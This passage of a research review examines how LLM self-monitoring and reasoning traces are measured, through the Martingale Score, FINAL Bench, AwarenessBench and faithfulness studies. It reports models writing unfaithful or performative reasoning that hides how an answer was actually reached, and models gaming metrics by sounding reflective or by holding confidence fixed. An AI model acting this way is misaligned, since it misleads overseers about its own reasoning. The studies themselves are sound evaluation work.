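He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, check traces against a rule that sound reasoning should obey whatever the answer. The rule, called the martingale property, is that a reasoner's present belief should not predict the direction of the next change:

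$$E[b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} \mid b_{\text{old}}] = 0$$

Here *b* is the probability that the reasoner gives to a claim, and *E* is the average over many cases. If you are 70 percent sure that a project will finish late, but expect to be 80 percent sure after an hour's thought, you should be 80 percent sure already. A belief of 0.7 can still change a lot. If it has a 70 percent chance of rising to 1 and a 30 percent chance of falling to 0, the average is still 0.7.

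The Martingale Score is the slope *M* when researchers regress the change in belief on the starting belief:

$$b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} = \beta_0 + M \cdot b_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose beliefs of 0.7 move on average to 0.8, and beliefs of 0.3 move to 0.2. The changes (+0.1 and −0.1) differ by 0.2 and the starting beliefs differ by 0.4, so the slope is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The calculation doesn't use an answer key, so it also works for questions about values.

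The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. They ran each model with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to hold on to its first view. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning.

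When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. These are slopes per reasoning step, so they can add up. If the forecasting slope stayed the same for ten steps, two beliefs that began 20 points apart would end about 29 points apart. The prompt to think critically barely helped. But when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

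The three negative scores are puzzling because they all came from predictions about papers under the prompt to hold on to the first view, which should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for these predictions, but they seem to have left out the minus signs. With the signs included, the average is about 0.057.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the positive scores, because a starting belief rated too high by chance makes the next change look too low, which pushes the slope down. But a model may routinely open cautiously and finish with a firm conclusion because that is how people write arguments, and this pattern could produce positive scores. The model may also have started out too cautious. If claims it rates at 70 percent turn out to be true 80 percent of the time, good reasoning should raise its confidence on average.

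The forecasts provide the best evidence that the score measures a real fault. Setups whose scores were further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of 0, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50 percent, and at 0.04 it was worse. If the models had only been correcting excessive caution, more movement should have improved their forecasts. He and colleagues did not establish the same relationship for the predictions about papers. They also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people on about 20 problems each, and the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. This shows that GPT-4o and people see similar levels of confidence in the text, but not that the text matches what the model computes.

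A model can also get a good score of exactly 0 by never changing its belief, because there would be no changes to predict from its starting belief. The score detects drift in one direction and cannot show that a model responds to evidence. He et al. suggest using it as a training objective, but a model could meet that objective by stating the same confidence throughout.

### Counting phrases

Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, tried to measure how models deliberate about other people. In each of more than 600 simulations, ten copies of a model talked for 16 turns while a facilitator put them under growing social pressure, including threats of exclusion. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to one another and write private monologues. Fukui then calculated three indices:

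- **Deliberation depth** counts phrases that state conditions, refer to someone else's viewpoint or consider alternatives, such as "from her perspective" and "another option".
- **Value consistency** is the share of pairs of dilemmas in which the model put the same value first, such as autonomy or group cohesion.
- **Other-recognition** counts references to other members by name or by their particular circumstances.

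The English-language results show how much the counts depend on length:

| Model | Deliberation | Per 1,000 characters | Value consistency | Other-recognition | Per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 265.3 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 39.2 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 122.6 | 2.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.2 | not available | 0.39 | 71.8 | not available |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 54.0 | 1.21 |

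Sonnet has the highest raw counts on both measures, but it wrote two and a half times as much as Qwen. Qwen has the highest rates per thousand characters on both, and GPT-4o mini is last by either method.

Sonnet and Llama have almost the same value consistency, yet Fukui calls Sonnet's "principled" and Llama's "defensive repetition". Fukui bases this distinction on Llama's low deliberation score, so it holds only if counting phrases measures deliberation, which nobody has shown. A model can write "another option would be" without considering the option, or weigh an alternative in words that are not on the list. Fukui acknowledges these problems, describes the indices as exploratory and not validated, and recommends replacing the keyword counts with classifications by a language model, checked against human judgment.

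The indices seem to measure something other than obedience to the prompt. GPT-4o mini generally repeated the wording of its ethical instructions more closely than the other models did, but it had the lowest scores on all three indices in English.

### Grading with a rubric

A model that grades reasoning can consider context that a keyword count misses. *FINAL Bench*, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced as the first benchmark of "functional metacognition", uses this method. It has 100 tasks, each with a hidden trap such as a misleading starting figure. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro grade each response, although all three are among the nine models tested.

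The rubric has five parts. Metacognitive accuracy (20 percent of the score) rewards a model for recognising its limits, and error recovery (25 percent) rewards it for finding and fixing mistakes. The other three parts cover the quality of the process, the integration of different perspectives and the correctness of the final answer.

On FINAL Bench, the models averaged 0.69 for metacognitive accuracy and 0.30 for error recovery when they answered in a single reply. FINAL Bench concludes that models can say they might be wrong but can't fix their errors, and its leaderboard calls a model with this profile a "Humble Deceiver". When the models drafted an answer, reviewed it and revised it, error recovery rose to 0.84 and the overall score rose by 14 points. FINAL Bench takes this as evidence that poor self-correction is the main obstacle to human-level AI.

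The breakdown of the gain suggests a different interpretation. Error recovery accounted for 94.8 percent of it and metacognitive accuracy for 5 percent. The other three parts, including final correctness, together contributed 0.2 percent, or about 0.03 points out of 100. The judges therefore saw far more error recovery but hardly any improvement in the answers. The review step required the models to write out criticisms and corrections, which the judges could reward. A model that avoided the trap in its first reply, or corrected itself before replying, would have had no correction to show.

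The benchmark's main validation compares model graders with human graders on 20 of the tasks, where Cohen's kappa was 0.87. Close agreement means that people and models apply the rubric in the same way. To show that the rubric measures self-correction, the developers would need to record the errors in each draft, then count how many the model corrected and how many correct statements it made wrong.

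### When the trace and the computation differ

All these scores depend on the assumption that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the information in the prompt affects the answer through the trace, and unfaithful if the information bypasses the trace. For example, a prompt may mention that an expert favours option B, and the model may switch to B while its trace gives other reasons. Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found models doing this.

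A model may also reach its answer long before the trace shows it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. On easy factual questions, they could read the final answer from the hidden states far earlier than a monitor could tell it from the text. This offers another explanation for a positive Martingale Score, since confidence in the text may grow as the model gradually reveals a decision it has already made.

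The same study also found evidence that reading traces can be informative. On hard science questions, the models' answers formed more gradually. Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where the internal signal shifted substantially, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) is less encouraging. It examined 1,704 steps that its method had flagged as confabulated, meaning that the model wrote them without doing the reasoning they describe. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, and in 90 percent of them the probability of that answer barely moved. A real check often confirms the answer, so this does not prove that every step was confabulated. But if many had been real checks, at least a few should have changed the answer.

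How much a single step matters is hard to judge from its wording. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the answer. They stopped a trace before and after the step, had the model continue 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The difference between the two shares is the step's advantage:

$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{with the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{before the step})$$

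While solving one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, from about 52 to 94 percent. A rubric would probably give both remarks the same credit for self-monitoring.

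Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot with wrong answers but much less with right ones. The traces came from small Qwen3 models, mostly working on mathematics, so judges may do better or worse elsewhere. A step with a low advantage isn't necessarily unfaithful, since the model may reach the same answer by several routes.

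Some written checks are useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when models checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64 to 84 percent. The models were also more likely to use the corrected steps than the original ones to derive a correct final answer. Du and colleagues found that steps dealing with uncertainty were among those most likely to matter in correct responses. The wording of a trace therefore provides some information about self-monitoring, but not enough to distinguish an empty check from a useful one.

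Comparing the text with the model's internal states may help show whether the written reasoning is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks both as the reasoning proceeds and suggests that faithful and unfaithful reasoning take different paths through the network's layers. Only researchers with access to a model's internals can use such a method.

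Training models on scores of their written reasoning could also teach them to sound reflective, which would make the reasoning less informative. The self-review prompt in FINAL Bench had nearly the same effect without any training.

### Changing the task or the evidence

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes judging reasoning by how it responds when researchers change something it should depend on. The paper illustrates the idea with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out the rule behind a transformation from a few before-and-after grids.

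Suppose the rule is that the largest shape turns red. Researchers could change the shapes' colours and positions but keep the rule, and the model should still recolour the largest shape. They could also keep the shapes' appearance and change the rule, so that the smallest shape turns red. A model that had learned the relevant relation would answer correctly after either change.

Researchers can also add evidence while the model is working. Suppose the model has proposed that the largest shape turns red, and a new example shows that the largest shape stays blue when it touches the edge of the grid. The model should add an exception for shapes at the edge and keep the rest of its rule. Kim and Kim describe the expected sequence as

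$$\Delta E \rightarrow \Delta Z \rightarrow \Delta B$$

where a change in the evidence (*E*) alters an intermediate proposal (*Z*), which then alters what the model does next (*B*). They look for three features in the revision. It should respond to relevant changes and not to irrelevant ones, affect the part of the proposal that the evidence bears on, and follow a similar pattern across comparable cases.

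These requirements help separate revision from repeated guessing. Two models may fail at first and later succeed, one by using the counterexample and the other by generating new rules until one works. Kim and Kim therefore want researchers to fix and report how much computation each model may use. Researchers can still take the intermediate proposal from the trace, but the model gets no credit for sounding thoughtful about it.

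Kim and Kim have not yet run such a test. The test requires researchers to decide in advance which changes are relevant, and it can be hard to alter one feature of a puzzle without affecting others. Kim and Kim also accept that different mechanisms could produce the same response. A correct response to a counterexample would not establish self-monitoring either, because a model could give one without keeping track of how reliable its own reasoning is.

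Researchers could narrow that gap by changing the model's reasoning instead of the puzzle. Li and colleagues suggest altering the outcome of a verification step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A related test would insert a wrong step into one copy of a model's trace and a correct but reworded step into another, then let the model continue from each. A model that monitored its reasoning should repair the wrong step and anything that depended on it, and leave the reworded one alone. Presenting the same text as somebody else's work would show whether the model was monitoring its own reasoning or noticing errors in whatever it read.

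## Where the tests agree and where they conflict

Each kind of test rules out only some explanations for a good score. The table describes the more careful versions of these tests, and many published ones control for less.

| Test | What the model does | What researchers score | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings | Answers, then rates its confidence | Meta-d′ relative to d′ | Skill at the task | Cues such as how familiar a question looks |
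| Keeping or withdrawing | Answers, then keeps or withdraws the answer | Withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones | A blanket policy | A trained habit of sounding sure or cautious |
| Delegating | Answers a question or passes it to a teammate | Match between its choices and its earlier results | Topic, length and apparent difficulty | Learned knowledge of which kinds of question it fails |
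| Self-prediction | Predicts its own answer | Advantage over another model trained on the same answers | General ability | Similarity between models, or simulation without monitoring |
| Concept injection | Says whether someone has altered its hidden states | Detections compared with false alarms | Inference from the visible text | A general sense that something is odd |
| Self-location | Identifies itself, its setting or the limits of its knowledge | Accuracy | General knowledge about AI | Self-descriptions learned in training |
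| Weighing other views | Revises its confidence after reading other answers | Change compared with a private review | The effect of thinking again | Deference to the majority |
| Scoring traces | Writes out its reasoning | Labelled steps, shifts in belief or a rubric | Length of the text | Text that doesn't match the computation |

Most of the tests agree that models have some information about their own errors or states, but that it is patchy. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds stronger evidence that models monitor themselves than that they act on the results of that monitoring.

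Claude models often do well. They took the top two places in Cacioli's battery, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in MEDLEY-BENCH, though mostly because of how well it wrote. But no Claude model made the top three in AwarenessBench. The tests disagree much more about other model families.

### Different verdicts on the same model

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in AwarenessBench, with 66.1 out of 100, but Cacioli originally listed it among the models that kept nearly every answer. The two results have little in common, because only two of the 15 functions that Li and colleagues score in AwarenessBench compare a model's judgment of its answers with whether they are right. These two make up about 15 percent of the total, and one of them uses expected calibration error (ECE), which can give a good score to a model that has the same confidence in every answer. Gemini could therefore have led the benchmark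 while being poor at spotting its errors.

The conflict has also shrunk since *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrected the battery's results in November. The original profile was based on the share of all its answers that a model kept, while the new classification also counts wrong answers separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro is not among the five models that failed the new check or gave unclear results, so it is one of the 15 whose withdrawals measurably tracked correctness and which kept between 40 and 90 percent of their errors. Both verdicts can be true because an accurate model makes few errors.

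Gemini's results differ again when the test uses its stated confidence. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's type 2 AUROC was 0.89 on applied and professional subjects but 0.49, or about chance, on natural science.

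DeepSeek R1 came second in AwarenessBench, with 64.2, but withdrew 95 percent of its right answers in the battery. Models aren't asked to keep or withdraw answers in AwarenessBench, so the withdrawals could not lower R1's score there. They may not express doubt, because on 37 percent of its right answers R1 both withdrew the answer and bet that it was correct. The next highest rate was 17 percent, for the small model Gemma 3 1B. On MMLU, R1's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77.

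The correction also affects the battery's sixth task, in which models could ask for hints. Cacioli's program marked 168 answers wrong on this task, but he found that about half of them were right, including "H₂O" written with a different subscript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore have made fewer than the six errors counted in its score, and the task is weaker evidence about which models ask for help when they need it.

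The tests also seem to conflict on how the most capable models perform. Newer models generally did better in the Delegate Game, while Cacioli described the battery's ranking as largely the reverse of accuracy. As noted earlier, accuracy and the withdraw delta were roughly unrelated. The remaining difference could come from the choice of models and questions. Ackerman compared models released over about a year and a half, on questions hard enough to produce many errors. Cacioli compared models available at the same time, on questions that the median model got 92 percent right. With so few errors, chance could easily hide a trend among the strongest models.

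The Delegate Game also penalises reluctance to hand questions to a teammate. This may be why GPT-5 did poorly there but came third in AwarenessBench, which involves no teammate.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists would want different methods of measuring the same property to give similar results (convergent validity). They would also want evidence that a test does not merely measure some other property, such as accuracy (discriminant validity), and that a model gets a similar score when it takes the test again (test-retest reliability).

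The best evidence on convergent validity comes from 20 models that took both the battery and the MMLU test. Cacioli measured how well each model's decisions in the battery separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well its stated confidence did so on MMLU. The rank correlation between the two was 0.00. Three Gemma 3 models passed the battery's check but had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro's withdrawals in the battery were unrelated to correctness, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.77.

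A high threshold for withdrawing could explain Gemini's results. A model can rank its answers well but be so confident in all of them that it withdraws almost none. This can't explain the Gemma models, whose decisions were more informative than their ratings. The tests also used different questions, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a decision instead of a number.

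Measurement error could hide a real relationship as well. Noise in two tests lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

AUROCs from random halves of the MMLU questions correlated at 0.87 across models, which implies a reliability of about 0.93 for the full set. The battery's reliability is less certain. Cacioli originally estimated it at 0.68 by comparing two groups of tasks, one of which included the misgraded task. If 0.68 is right for the withdrawals, a true correlation of 0.8 should appear as about 0.64, and a measured correlation of zero across 20 models would be very unlikely. If the reliability is only 0.3, the same true correlation should appear as about 0.42, and measuring zero would be much less surprising.

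Cacioli had also argued that the battery agreed with his signal detection study of four smaller models, because in both studies the more accurate models seemed worse at monitoring themselves. But the studies shared no models or questions, and convergent validity requires comparing the same models' scores on both tests. The pattern also hasn't held up in either study.

The battery's low correlation with accuracy is evidence of discriminant validity only if the battery is reliable, since random scores would also show a low correlation. AUROC has the opposite problem, since it tends to rise with task performance.

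In the AwarenessBench paper, Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from general ability because models with similar results on ordinary benchmarks can have very different awareness scores. Their main example is a gap of 24.2 between DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, which have nearly identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The gap can't be in points, because all 18 scores fall within 20.3 points of each other. Noise or the benchmark's mixture of unrelated tasks could also produce a gap. Scores on two functions, listing the conditions used to solve a puzzle and giving consistent answers about oneself, tended to fall as the overall score rose.

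Evidence on retesting is scarce. Cacioli reran GLM-5 on MMLU questions after three months. On the 598 questions in both runs, the model got the same result, right or wrong, 98.5 percent of the time, but its confidence ratings correlated at only 0.71. Both runs used a temperature of 0, which should remove most randomness, so confidence may be less stable than the answers themselves. The battery has no retest, but Cacioli repeatedly classified the models using a random half of the questions, and only 6 of the 20 verdicts reliably stayed the same.

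Data-processing errors can matter as much as unstable models. Cacioli's program filled in a value of 50 when GPT-oss-120B gave no readable confidence on MMLU, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. Removing these values raised the model's AUROC from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.80, one of the highest in the study.

The July 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues found similarly mixed results in the wider literature. Metacognitive sensitivity was generally weak to moderate. Models were underconfident on a coaching task but overconfident on several others. Larger models usually did better, but in one study of digit manipulation, the smallest reasoning models in some families had the most informative confidence.

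Some of this variation may come from how researchers measure confidence. The survey reports meta-d′/d′ ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers used token probabilities, and 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence. These figures come from different models and questions, so they don't show how much the method matters. Liu and colleagues found little systematic work on the effect of the method, and no common procedure that would make the results comparable.

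### One ability or several

If the tests all measured one ability, models that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. The results so far show little of this pattern, though unreliable tests would also produce weak correlations. A single factor did explain most of the variation in MEDLEY-BENCH's written scores, but the same judges rated the same texts on every dimension, so their general impression of the writing could have produced that factor.

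Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each of six supposed states. To vary evaluation awareness, they introduced the same maths question with either a notice that the answer would be scored or a remark that a friend was asking casually. For self-assessed capability, they told the model it was either a mathematical expert or a small model that often made mistakes. The other states concerned risk, effort, the audience's expertise and how strictly to stick to the question.

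Simple classifiers could identify from the hidden states which prompt in a pair the model had read, with almost perfect accuracy for the two largest Qwen models. The six classifiers relied on nearly perpendicular directions. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of six independent states, but directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. When they compared the raw differences between paired prompts, one shared component explained 68 to 97 percent of the variance. They describe it as a general signal that the prompt has changed.

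The classifiers also worked on a new set of questions, with an average accuracy of 81 percent for the Qwen models. Li and colleagues argue that this rules out task-specific shortcuts. However, the new questions followed the same kinds of introductory sentence, so a classifier that only recognised the wording would have worked too.

Adding some directions to the models' hidden states changed their behaviour, but adding others did not. The direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect on its own. Pushing a 14-billion-parameter model towards the "expert" state raised its accuracy on school maths from 25 to 44 percent. These percentages match 4 and 7 right answers out of 16, the number of questions in another of the study's tests, so the gain may be only three answers.

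The study suggests that models represent several features of their situation separately. It doesn't show whether self-monitoring is a single ability, because none of the six states is a judgment about whether a particular answer is right. A model told that it often makes mistakes has received information about itself without monitoring anything.

Earlier results slightly favor the view that self-monitoring involves several processes rather than one. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude's abilities to detect an injected concept and to disown a prefilled word depended on different layers. Kumaran and colleagues found that models' confidence ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for their answer probabilities. A more decisive experiment would disable the internal signal behind a model's confidence ratings and test whether its withdrawals, delegation and predictions of its own errors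 also got worse.

### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. AwarenessBench and the Delegate Game include no models released after 2025, and the best-known self-prediction results come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Cacioli collected his MMLU data in March and April 2026. Few of the tests cover the strongest models of late 2026, although Variengien's quick experiments on self-identification included Claude Fable 5.2.

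Old rankings may not carry over to new models, because a model's score can rise for different reasons. Cacioli examined questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B answered 83 percent of them correctly, but was almost as confident as its predecessor on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 to 0.77 for Gemma 4, mainly because the newer model made fewer confident errors.

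Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 percent of Opus 4.1's confident errors. On the ones it still got wrong, its average confidence was 81, compared with 89 for Opus 4.1. Confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 86 to 78, on the ones it corrected. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have become more doubtful about difficult questions in general, which is useful, but not specifically about the answers it still got wrong. Cacioli nevertheless calls the lower confidence on the remaining errors a genuine improvement in monitoring.

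### When a test becomes a training target

Developers could train models to do better on any of these tests, so a higher score might reflect better self-monitoring or only familiarity with the test. A model trained to rate itself highly and repeat its answers would score better on AwarenessBench. Even without deliberate training, models may learn the answers to public tests such as the battery, whose questions and code are freely available.

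Training on one measure can also worsen results on another. The method described earlier that taught models to decline questions made them worse at judging what they knew. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that using human feedback to train GPT-4 for general approval made its answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because confident replies earned higher rewards.

Li and colleagues advise against using AwarenessBench as a training target. They single out the two functions that tend to fall as the overall score rises, and want developers to watch these as warning signs instead. They worry about safety because the effects of giving a model a persistent view of itself are unknown. Their advice also helps with measurement, because a warning sign is less informative once developers have trained a model to control it.

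A controlled version of such training could help show whether the tests measure the same thing. Researchers could train a model only to keep its right answers and withdraw its wrong ones, then give it the other tests with new questions. Suppose its withdraw delta rose from 20 to 60 points while its accuracy stayed the same. If its confidence ratings and delegation choices also improved, the tests would probably depend on a shared ability. If only the delta rose, the model would probably have learned how to respond to one kind of prompt.
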